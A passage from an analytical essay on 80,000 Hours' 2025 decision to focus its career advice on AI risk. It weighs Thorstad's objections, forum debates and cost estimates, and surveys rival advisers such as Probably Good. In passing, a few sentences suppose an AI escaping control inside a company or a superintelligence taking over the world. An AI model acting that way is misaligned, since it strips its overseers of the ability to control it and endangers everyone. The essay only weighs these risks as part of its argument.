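These figures are rough and could be too high or too low. The budget also pays for the podcast, the videos and the advisers, all of which lead to changes that the job-board count misses. But some of the 181 placements may date from earlier years, and 80,000 Hours' placement counts include fellowships and volunteer positions, which may not change a career. The early figure of $2,000 is much lower largely because it is much easier to persuade someone to change their plans than to help them get a new job.

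Whether $115,000 is a good price depends on what the person does next. At $3,000 per life, the same money given to a global health charity would save about 38 lives. If each person who works on AI risk saves 8,000 lives, as Todd estimates, the advice would be well worth its cost even if she were only 1% better than whoever would otherwise have had her job. If the true figure were 80, the lowest considered earlier, she would have to be about twice as productive as that person, assuming they would have done nothing useful elsewhere.

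## What are the objections to concentrating advice on AI, and how are they answered?

Some critics doubt that AI risk work does enough good to make moving people into it worth a lot. Others accept that AI may be the most pressing problem but think the largest adviser shouldn't put nearly all its effort into AI.

### How much is a lower risk worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is very high have less reason to find reducing it overwhelmingly important, not more. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

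$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity probably won't last long. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of extinction falls by f × r, and surviving the century is worth v/r (the century itself plus everything expected after it), so the gain is

$$f \times r \times \frac{v}{r} = f \times v$$

Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. Halving the 20% risk removes ten times as much risk, but someone who believes the risk is that high also expects the future they would save to be shorter, so the two effects cancel out.

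Longtermists often get much larger answers by counting everyone who might ever live, which could be 10^52 people by one estimate. In this model, nearly all of those people would almost certainly never live, because at a 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10^969.

The case for astronomical value needs the risk to fall steeply once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Thorstad's figures show how steep and how soon. They give the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth:

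| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(His text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.) Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall like this, because technology created the danger and will keep advancing. He also finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to rely on.

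In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that AI itself could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. This is a large omission when the risk in question is AI, because a system powerful enough to take over the world could probably also prevent most later catastrophes. But control by a single entity is close to the concentration of power that 80,000 Hours ranks among its top problems, so it is an awkward solution to rely on.

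Thorstad's result is also much less damaging to the career advice than it looks. He compares the value of reducing risk with astronomical numbers, not with a malaria charity. A century of life for 8 billion people is 800 billion years. If 10,000 people cut a 10% risk to 9%, as Todd finds plausible, they remove a tenth of the risk, which is worth a tenth of those years, or 8 million years per person. Someone whose donations save 400 children, at 60 years each, adds 24,000 years. AI risk work is then over 300 times better even if humanity never reaches safety. To match the donor, one person would have to remove only about one part in 33 million of the risk.

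This comparison still counts people born over the next several centuries, and it accepts Todd's guess about tractability without testing it. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors puts the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates, perhaps low enough to threaten the whole case for prioritizing it. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the EA Forum, calls his objections thoughtful but rejects that conclusion.

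### Will AI advance fast enough to be so dangerous?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) also doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people, because this would take so much growth. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. By month 17.9 an AI is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the curve becomes infinite at month 18. Fast growth often levels off. A famous model published in 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

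He expects research to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

Yet chips kept improving at the same rate throughout, because companies spent much more on research. Harder problems slow progress only if research effort doesn't grow fast enough to compensate, and AI that does research could increase that effort enormously. METR's 2026 finding that AI is probably already speeding up AI development partly supports this reply, though a doubling of the pace is far less than a thousandfold rise in intelligence.

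Much of AI risk doesn't depend on such a rise. AI that is only as good as skilled people, but cheap and obedient, could let a small group seize power or help someone engineer a pandemic. Thorstad's paper gives more reason to doubt a sudden takeover by a superintelligence than to doubt these risks.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, have a different reason to expect slow change. They divide the change into four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. They expect the last stage to take decades, and Narayanan says it hasn't really begun even in software engineering. They still think AI is important, and compare it to the industrial revolution.

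As the section on timelines explained, an AI could escape control inside a company before offices have reorganised. But if Narayanan is right about everything else, governments will have decades to write laws and people will have time to train. That would weaken the case for quickly dropping other causes more than it would weaken the case for ranking AI highly.

### Do people alive today justify the priority?

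Readers debated this in the comments on 80,000 Hours' March 2025 announcement on the EA Forum. Zach Groff, who works on AI full-time and is mostly persuaded of longtermism, was disappointed by the new strategy. He argued existential risk comes first only for people who accept longtermism, and perhaps only for those who accept "fanatical" views, on which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a near-certain smaller one. He thought a central organisation should give some weight to causes that don't need such views.

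Groff asked whether the next dollar or person does more good on existential risk than on malaria or factory farming. Several people replied that nobody needs philosophy to object to being killed along with their children. That is true, but it doesn't answer his question, because preventing something terrible may not be the best use of the next dollar.

One commenter did try to compare them, estimating that campaigning for a pause in AI development might cost a few billion dollars per year of delay, or about $1 for each person's extra year of life. This assumes that everyone would otherwise die and that the campaign would work. If each assumption has a 10% chance of being true, the cost rises to about $100 per year of life. A charity that saves a child's life for $3,000 provides a year of life for about $50.

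Todd's calculation for people alive today gave AI risk work a 20-fold advantage over donating to global health, but the advantage disappeared if 10,000 people could lower the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. So someone fairly optimistic about what the work achieves can justify putting AI above global health by counting present lives alone. That doesn't show that AI work beats work on factory farming, which Groff thinks looks much more cost-effective in the near term. Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' website, told Groff that the risks are high enough to put first without fanaticism, though this might require some concern for future beings. Her view seems about right, so a reader who gives future people no weight has good reason to be less sure of the ranking than 80,000 Hours is.

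### Can the work succeed?

Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, thinks AI is so dangerous that trying to help the transition to AGI go well is hopeless. He sees no credible way to align AGI or to negotiate and enforce treaties in time, and says 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop AGI development instead. He also thinks sending talented people to AI companies has failed to make those companies safer.

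Koehler replied that she is much less pessimistic than Miller about alignment and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to stop developing such a profitable technology. She added that working out how a long pause could happen is within the new strategy. They disagree about which kind of AI work to do, so Miller's objection, even if correct, is not a reason to go back to working on global health.

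Another commenter worried that if people succeed in keeping control of a superintelligence and still want to eat meat, the number of suffering animals could grow to hundreds of trillions. A staff member answered that this is one reason for the phrase "making AGI go well", which includes preventing bad values from becoming permanent as well as preventing extinction. He wasn't sure how tractable such problems are, and neither is anyone else. For someone who cares mainly about animals, that uncertainty is a serious objection to moving from a charity with measurable results to AI work.

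### Does the next person add less?

Under 80,000 Hours' framework, each new person working on AI risk adds less as the field gains people and money. The organization also accepted in its announcement that the causes it was leaving would become more neglected, which makes them more pressing by the same reasoning.

How much this matters depends on tractability. Suppose growth from 1,000 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by one percentage point, with logarithmic returns. The first recruit would save about 35,000 people alive today and the last about 3,500, which is still nearly nine times the 400 that a donor might save. The table shows how large the field could become before a newcomer would do no more good than the donor:

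| Fall in risk as the field grows from 1,000 people to 10,000 | Size at which a newcomer only matches the donor |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 87,000 |
| 0.33 points | 29,000 |
| 0.1 points | 8,700 |
| 0.05 points | 4,300 |
| 0.01 points | 870 |

Crowding won't be a reason to leave AI for many years if the more hopeful assumptions are right. Under the less hopeful ones, the field is already close to the limit or past it, with a few thousand people and perhaps 2,000 more trained each year.

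The usual answer is that very few people work on some parts of AI risk so far. 80,000 Hours says, without giving a source, that only tens of people work on AI-enabled concentration of power. If 30 people do, and the problem is as large and as solvable as alignment, a newcomer would do over 30 times as much good there as in a field of 1,000 people.

But tiny fields also fill up fast. If 300 people follow the advice, a field of 30 becomes one of 330, and the next person may add only an eleventh as much as before. Tiny fields also have few employers, so the answer works well for someone who can start a project or bring her own research questions, but less well for someone who needs a vacancy.

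### What if one adviser is wrong?

If many advisers make independent mistakes, their errors partly cancel, but if one adviser steers most people, a single mistake sends them all the wrong way. Groff made a version of this point when he said that organisations like 80,000 Hours set the tone for the whole community, so they should give some weight to rules of thumb such as not betting everything on one issue.

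Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, answered that she wanted organisations to act on what they believe and not let their audiences miss the biggest thing happening in the world. She admitted that the change could still be a mistake if AI risk was smaller than the staff thought, or if the new focus put off part of the audience or damaged the community that new ideas and people come from.

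Uncertainty about which problem matters most isn't enough reason to spread people out. Suppose two problems have 1,000 workers each, and there is a 70% chance that only work on the first matters and a 30% chance that only work on the second does. If returns are logarithmic, an adviser who can place a few hundred people should send them all to the first problem. The second becomes equally good once 1,333 people have been added to the first, and from then on three in every ten should go to the second. So the objection matters when an adviser moves enough people to change the size of a field. 80,000 Hours probably does, since it claims to have supported more than 1,000 moves into a field of a few thousand people at most.

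An adviser that studies only one problem may also be slow to notice a mistake. 80,000 Hours planned to do "little to no investigation" of careers in causes unrelated to AI, but it would have to keep studying those causes to know whether one had become more pressing than AI. Even one or two researchers working on them would help.

### A promise to change course

One forum reader suggested, as a partial remedy, that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to many causes if its short timelines prove wrong, for example if investment in AI falls below a stated amount or models fail a stated benchmark by 2030. The reader thought this would reassure people in other causes that the change could be reversed. 80,000 Hours hasn't published any such conditions.

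The two suggested tests have problems. Investment could collapse in a financial crash while the technology stayed just as dangerous, and a model could pass a benchmark without being AGI. Another commenter raised the second problem with the announcement, which cited a forecast on the website Metaculus as evidence that AGI was plausible by 2030. An AI could meet the forecast's criteria by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person, none of which shows that it could replace an office worker for a week. Niel Bowerman, 80,000 Hours' chief executive, agreed that the Metaculus question was a mediocre proxy. He had included it to show how far forecasts had moved, and said the staff mostly used a definition from Google DeepMind.

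It would be better to tie any condition for reconsidering the focus on AI to a lasting change in forecasts. A single forecast wouldn't work, since some respected forecasters moved their dates by several years in 2026 alone. 80,000 Hours could say, for example, that it will review the strategy publicly if its staff's median date for AGI stays later than 2040 for two years. That would allow for unforeseen events better than an automatic return to many causes, and it would still make it harder to change the standard later.

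80,000 Hours has its own reasons to be slow to change focus, because it now has staff and a video channel devoted to AI, and a reputation tied to it. When a reader asked what would happen to its credibility if AI levelled off, Koehler accepted that it might suffer, and said that AI levelling off would be worse for the organisation's impact but better for the world. She deserves credit for saying so, but this is easier to say before years of work depend on the answer.

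### Fewer ways in

Many people who now work on AI risk first came to effective altruism to help poor people or animals. Groff cited a survey in which about 30% of people in the movement said they wouldn't have got involved if it hadn't focused on their top cause, and for most of them that cause isn't existential risk.

Romain, who managed the French translation of the career guide, offered himself as an example. He found 80,000 Hours while looking for a career that did good, and says he would almost certainly have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and in 2024 the largest part of his donations went to AI. He also co-founded a French organisation that raises money for effective charities.

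An organiser at the University of Chicago said his student group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply to 80,000 Hours for advice. The organisers were already uneasy about the emphasis on AI and expected to stop doing this. Another commenter thought that sending students for general advice that led only to AI would feel like a bait and switch. A third replied that it was better for 80,000 Hours to be open about its views than to appear neutral.

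A commenter called Rocky asked 80,000 Hours to keep its name for advice across many causes and launch the AI work under a new one. She thought no newer group could soon match its 13 years of refinement, public trust and prominence in search results. Koehler suggested "10,000 Hours" as a possible name for a second website, but leaned toward changing the existing one because a new site would need time to build an audience.

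One commenter argued that somebody should advise across all causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate. Another replied that somebody should also give excellent advice on AI careers immediately, and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate for that too. He suggested it was better to ask which gap someone else could fill more easily. Other advisers already covered global health and animal welfare, which supports 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on AI, but they were much smaller.

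The staff acknowledged the loss of newcomers. Messinger called it a real setback but thought it was worth accepting. Koehler hoped to make up for it by reaching new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency.

As a rough calculation, if 1,000 people find a broad site and 10% end up working on AI risk, that makes 100 people. A narrow site that loses 30% of those visitors has to persuade 14.3% of the remaining 700 to match that. This doesn't seem unrealistic, particularly with the much larger audience that the videos have brought. But the calculation counts only AI work, so it leaves out everyone who would have gone on to help animals or the poor. 80,000 Hours also narrowed its site less than critics feared, because it kept the career guide.

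### No warning, and one large funder

Some people objected less to the decision than to how they learnt of it. One newcomer to the movement complained that 80,000 Hours had not consulted the public or given any warning. Nick Laing, who also disagreed with the change, thought the announcement was tone-deaf because it left out the most likely downsides, such as making people in global health and animal welfare feel sidelined.

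Bowerman apologised for not doing more to soften the blow. He said that 80,000 Hours exists to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism, and that he was grateful to people working on other causes. Koehler, who had reviewed the post, wished she had shown more clearly how much the staff had thought about the downsides. Messinger said they had been discussing the change for more than a year.

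Whether 80,000 Hours had a duty to consult anyone depends on how hard it is to replace. One commenter argued that an organisation has a stronger duty to share something close to a natural monopoly, such as the movement's main forum, whereas anyone can set up a rival career advice service. This is a good argument against giving outsiders a veto, but it doesn't explain why student groups couldn't have had a few months' notice, since the staff had been discussing the idea for so long.

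A longer-running concern is whether 80,000 Hours is independent of its main funder, Coefficient Giving, which provides most of its money. If that was true of the 2025 budget, the funding came to more than $5 million that year. Coefficient Giving's founders have also supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, so an adviser who recommends nonprofits in the field will inevitably recommend many of the foundation's grantees.

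Rodriguez properly disclosed both relationships in her November 2026 appeal, but her list of the most useful work came from Claire Zabel of the foundation. In this case, the foundation paid for the advice, supplied much of its content and funded some of the employers that could benefit from it. The 2025 forum announcement doesn't mention the organisation's funding.

None of this shows that money pushed 80,000 Hours toward AI. Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on global health and farm animals, so it had no obvious reason to want its grantee to abandon those causes. It has also been a demanding funder, as Ajeya Cotra's check of the claimed career changes showed.

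The more likely problem is that the foundation and the adviser make the same mistakes. If the foundation overrates a type of work, it will fund too many of those jobs, and an adviser that learns from the same people may then recommend them. 80,000 Hours could reduce this risk with little effort by marking the jobs on its board whose employers share its main funder, and by asking people the foundation has turned down which work they think it neglects.

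### What the advice asks of people

A reader of the announcement thought they might be decent at AI safety work, but had decided against it partly because it would "totally fry my nerves". They asked how 80,000 Hours dealt with the effect of existential risk on young people's mental health. A staff member said it had nothing official on that, though it did have advice for people who find the case for a problem convincing but don't feel motivated by it. The staff member added that such reactions are one reason not to recommend AI work to everyone.

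That answer is sensible for people who can read it and feel excused. It may not help someone who sees a video about human extinction, applies for dozens of jobs and hears nothing back. If each application has a 2% chance of success, 36% of people will have no offer after 50 applications. They may conclude that they have failed at the most important task in the world, even though most of them were competing for too few places.

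Rejections contain some information, but it builds up slowly. Suppose half of applicants are strong, with a 6% chance of success at each attempt, and half are weaker, with a 2% chance. After ten rejections, the chance that an applicant is in the weaker half rises only from 50% to 60%. After 50, it is 89%. An adviser could tell people this before they start and help them decide how many attempts to make before trying another kind of work.

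People who already do useful work elsewhere have more to lose by switching to AI. In March 2025, one commenter defended 80,000 Hours' new strategy by pointing out that it gave people with good careers in other causes no reason to move, since they weren't the organization's main audience. Rodriguez wrote in the same discussion that invertebrate welfare, global health and wild animal suffering were still "incredibly important and neglected", but twenty months later she asked people working on such problems to stop.

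She defends the request by arguing that the situation had become far more urgent, and that if AI risk work does 20 or 100 times as much good, it makes sense to ask even if many people fail to find a job. If 100 people resign from charities where they each do the same amount of good, and 20 of them find work on AI risk, those 20 have to do at least five times as much good as before to make up for what the other 80 gave up. If half of the 20 displace equally good candidates who then do nothing useful, the 20 each have to do ten times as much.

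If the new work does 100 times as much good as the old, the move is clearly worthwhile for the group, though not for the 80 people who gave up their jobs for nothing. The move does harm if the new work does only three times as much good. People who wait for an offer before resigning avoid most of this loss, so the request to stop other work should have included a clear warning not to resign before getting an offer.

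## Who advises people who want to work on other causes?

Long before 2025, 80,000 Hours left some people for others to advise. In a 2020 post on what 80,000 Hours would and wouldn't provide, Todd said that at least half its effort went on English speakers aged 20 to 35 who might enter one of its priority paths. It planned no new detailed articles on global health or animal welfare, and its advisers could speak to only about a fifth of applicants. He listed gaps he hoped others would fill, including advice for people who put global health or factory farming first, people over 35, and people who wanted advice in a language other than English.

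Several organisations now cover parts of that list. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI in March 2025, it named two of them, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

### Probably Good

Omer and Sella Nevo, two brothers who had given career advice in Israel for several years, founded Probably Good in response to Todd's post. The organization advises people across many causes and at any stage of their careers, starting from their own values and circumstances. It publishes a career guide and profiles of causes and career paths, and runs a job board. The founders liked the name partly because it made their uncertainty clear, though one early reader thought it suggested a lack of ambition.

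Probably Good stayed small until late 2024, when Coefficient Giving gave it a grant to expand. The founders moved to the board, and a new director restarted the advising service almost from scratch. According to Probably Good's *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), over the next 18 months or so it held more than 500 calls and helped over 85 people move into high-impact careers. It had helped one-seventeenth as many people do so in its previous evaluation period, which means about five. Its newsletter had reached 13,000 subscribers, and vacancies on its job board were getting 150,000 clicks a year.

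The team had also run 18 workshops and looked for candidates for 11 vacancies. It paused both because it had hired only two advisers, and they were running the programmes in their spare hours.

Probably Good judges how many of the 85 would have changed careers anyway by asking them, then considering things like which of its services they used. It calls this method a work in progress. If its count should be halved, as Cotra's check suggested for 80,000 Hours' count, the true number is a little over 40.

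### Animal Advocacy Careers

Animal Advocacy Careers helps people find work that reduces the suffering of farmed animals. It offers an online course, a job board, calls of 30 to 60 minutes and a database that employers can search. In September 2026 it was also taking applications for a free ten-week course on running campaigns to change how companies treat animals. The Humane League, an animal charity, leads the course. Students run a campaign of their own, and the best students get referrals to employers.

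The organisation is growing quickly. It spent about $371,000 in 2024, according to *Animal Advocacy Careers* from Impala, which compiles data on nonprofits. Open Philanthropy's *Animal Advocacy Careers* lists two smaller grants followed by one of $1.5 million in 2025, about four times what the organisation spent in 2024. In autumn 2026, the organisation was looking for a chief operating officer.

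Its results are less clear. In its first five years, Animal Advocacy Careers filled 105 roles and spent $950,000, or about $9,000 a role. Two years later, it said in job advertisements that it had helped more than 400 people into roles they probably wouldn't otherwise have got. That increase would require about 150 placements a year, but it counted only 26 such placements in 2024. The extra money may explain some of the rise, though the two totals probably don't count the same thing.

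In a comment on *Why you should apply for career advising*, a member of the organisation's staff corrected an impression that its calls had achieved more, and said the team knew of only eight career changes that a year of advising had led to. The organisation held over 100 coaching sessions that year, so at most about one in 12 led to a known change. Its two randomised trials were inconclusive, but they are still better evidence than any of these counts.

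### Other advisers

High Impact Professionals runs a group programme that helps mid-career and senior people plan a career change. Todd said they were one of the groups that 80,000 Hours served badly. High Impact Professionals also keeps a directory of 4,500 professionals that employers can search. According to its summary on the EA Forum, it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and help from volunteers.

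The organisation values that year's work at $2.5 million, or 16.2 times the cost, which implies that it spent about $154,000. Each career change therefore cost roughly $3,000, or less if some of the money went towards the 70 or so donation pledges it also encouraged. The organisation made the estimate itself, but it removed some earlier career changes from its count after they fell through.

Christians for Impact has profiles of problems including global poverty, missions, nuclear risk and AI. Its advisers offer to pray with clients, encourage them to give away 10% of their income, and avoid subjects such as whether insects or AI systems are sentient.

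In mid-2025, the Career Advising Meta Forum, a working group of advisers, published the fullest overview of the field, a list of 17 organisations. It included groups for doctors and for people in Germany, Norway, Sweden and France. Excluding 80,000 Hours and Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into AI safety, the 14 organisations that gave figures together advised about 2,500 to 2,700 people a year, compared with 1,400 to 1,600 for 80,000 Hours.

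So the other advisers together were already seeing more people than 80,000 Hours, though the total counts a six-month mentorship the same as a half-hour call, and counts anyone who went to three advisers three times. Some of these people wanted to work on AI. The Swiss group, for example, had a strong focus on AI safety because many researchers in the field live in Zurich. The list is more than a year old, so some of the smaller groups may have changed or closed.

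### Should an adviser rank causes?

In the discussion of his 2020 post, Todd said that he could imagine a version of 80,000 Hours that didn't rank causes, but that it would lose "one of the most informative parts of our advice". He also thought promoting causes the staff didn't believe in would mislead readers about what the staff valued. He wanted advice on global poverty or animals to come from people who put that cause first.

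A former organiser of local effective altruism groups disagreed. He said civil servants have political opinions and still give ministers impartial advice. But a minister usually arrives with aims and wants to know how to achieve them, like a client who has already settled on animal welfare. A client who asks which cause to choose wants an opinion about aims, and an adviser who has one but withholds it isn't giving her much help.

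Probably Good gives more weight than 80,000 Hours to moral and factual uncertainty, so it concentrates on decision-making tools. It refers committed longtermists to 80,000 Hours. Its founders decided that its neutrality would not extend to well-established evidence or matters on which experts agree. On that principle, an adviser can tell a client that bed nets prevent malaria, but should let her decide how much people who don't exist yet matter compared with a child who has malaria now. Where the answer affects the advice, the adviser should point out which assumptions make a path look promising.

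Animal Advocacy Careers has already chosen a cause when clients come for advice, but it still argues for that choice. Its *Course curriculum* includes the organization's own ratings of farmed animal suffering for scale, neglectedness and solvability.

A client who isn't shown a ranking loses more if she would have accepted it. In that case, if 80,000 Hours is right about AI, she might miss a chance to do 20 or 100 times as much good. If she gives future generations little weight, much of the case for the ranking doesn't apply to her, and good advice within her own cause may help her far more than the ranking would. In Hilton's comparison, the best health programme was about 50 times as cost-effective as the median one. An adviser can help her find work on the best programmes without comparing global health with other causes.

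Client-led advice can also be less than candid. If advisers leave out ideas that clients may find strange, as those at Christians for Impact do, clients may never hear an argument that would have changed their minds. The advisers presumably think raising those ideas would drive people away. They would do better to mention briefly that other advisers rank the problems differently, and why, and then help the client.

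The two approaches overlap, since 80,000 Hours' *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?* also encourages readers to form their own view. A commenter on *Should 80,000 Hours have more near-termist career content*, a forum post by a doctor, suggested letting readers switch between two rankings of careers, one for people who put the long-term future first and one for people who don't. Readers would still get the information a ranking provides, and they could see how much the ranking depends on values.

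### What each would tell a nurse

Suppose a nurse is 34, has worked in hospitals for ten years, earns $60,000 and cares most about global health.

80,000 Hours would first ask whether global health is where she can do the most good. Its guide ranks AI risk and engineered pandemics well above global health, and pandemic prevention would probably suit her background better than most AI work. If she stayed with global health, she would find only junior vacancies in the field on the organisation's job board, plus links to other boards. She might not get a call with an adviser either, since 80,000 Hours held about one call for every seven applications in 2024.

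Its older advice to clinicians would still be useful to her. Lewis argued that a doctor's donations may do more good than his practice, and that medical research or some other direct work might do more than either. The same reasoning applies to a nurse, even though she earns less. If it takes $3,000 to save a life, she could save about two lives a year by giving away 10% of her salary. That is at least as many as Lewis thought one more doctor saves in a whole career.

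Probably Good would start from her interest in global health and ask what kind of work she wants. It could give her its profile of global health and development. Its *Careers in medicine*, written with the group High Impact Medicine, covers ways to do more good without a complete change of career, though mainly for doctors and medical students. Probably Good also supports effective giving, so it might well make the same point about donations.

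Her options depend partly on whether she wants to keep treating patients. Devex's *Global health jobs* says that global health programmes employ nurses and other clinicians, but that these staff rarely deal with patients directly. If she would miss the patients, she could look for work in a clinic in a poor country. In *Providence or fate I sometimes pinch myself*, a doctor who has done such work thinks that the best time for doctors to go is after two to four years of practice, ideally with a diploma or short course in tropical medicine. She has more than enough experience, so she would mainly need the course. She could then try a six-month placement before giving up her job.

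She would get more practical help from Probably Good, but she should read the case for pandemic prevention before she commits, because it may appeal to her for the same reasons that global health does. When someone asked under Probably Good's *Relaunching our 1-1 career advising service* which of the two to approach for a call, the reply was to apply to both.

### How much of the gap is left?

The three main alternatives are still far smaller than 80,000 Hours:

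| | 80,000 Hours | Probably Good | Animal Advocacy Careers | High Impact Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 50 | Two advisers hired; total not published | A "small" team | 1.6 full-time in 2025 |
| Annual spending | $10.43 million (2025 budget) | Not published | $371,000 (2024) | About $154,000 (2025, implied) |
| People advised | 1,317 calls in 2024 | 500+ calls in about 18 months | 275–300 a year | About 120 in 2024 |
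| Reported moves | 181 through the job board | 85+ in about 18 months | 26 in 2024 | 50+ in 2025 |

Probably Good comes closest to filling the gap in one-to-one advice. Student groups that no longer want to send everyone to 80,000 Hours can send people there instead. A university organiser asked whether Probably Good could take all the students who finish an introductory course, about 13 a quarter at the University of Chicago, and it encouraged them all to apply.

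The gap in reach is much wider. Judging by its figures for 2022 and its growth since, 80,000 Hours had about 550,000 newsletter subscribers by 2024, more than 40 times as many as Probably Good has now. So someone who has never heard of effective altruism and searches for a career that does good is still much more likely to find 80,000 Hours. She will at least find a broad career guide and old articles on other causes there, but the articles will go out of date unless someone else does the research.

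All three alternatives also depend on Coefficient Giving, the foundation that provides most of 80,000 Hours' money. It paid for Probably Good's expansion, gave High Impact Professionals enough to run for another two years, and, under its former name, made the $1.5 million grant to Animal Advocacy Careers. These grants suggest that the foundation wants people in other causes to have advice, but if its priorities changed, most of the field could shrink at once.

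Some causes have no adviser of their own. In its March 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours suggested that someone start a careers organisation for biosecurity, nuclear security or both. The Career Advising Meta Forum listed none a few months later, and nobody seems to have founded one since. High Impact Medicine covered pandemics, but only for doctors and medical students. A microbiologist or an engineer would have to go to a general adviser or to 80,000 Hours, which still advises on biosecurity where it overlaps with AI.

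Outside medicine, global health is in a similar position, since Probably Good covers it as one cause among many. People interested in the environment have a little more choice. Effective Environmentalism had a free career guide and an online community in mid-2025, though it couldn't say how many people it advised. Conservation Careers' *Highlights from 2025* describes a coaching service outside effective altruism that was continuing into 2026. Nuclear weapons seem to be the worst-served cause. An arms control specialist considering her next job can read 80,000 Hours' old profile of the problem but is unlikely to find an adviser who knows the employers.
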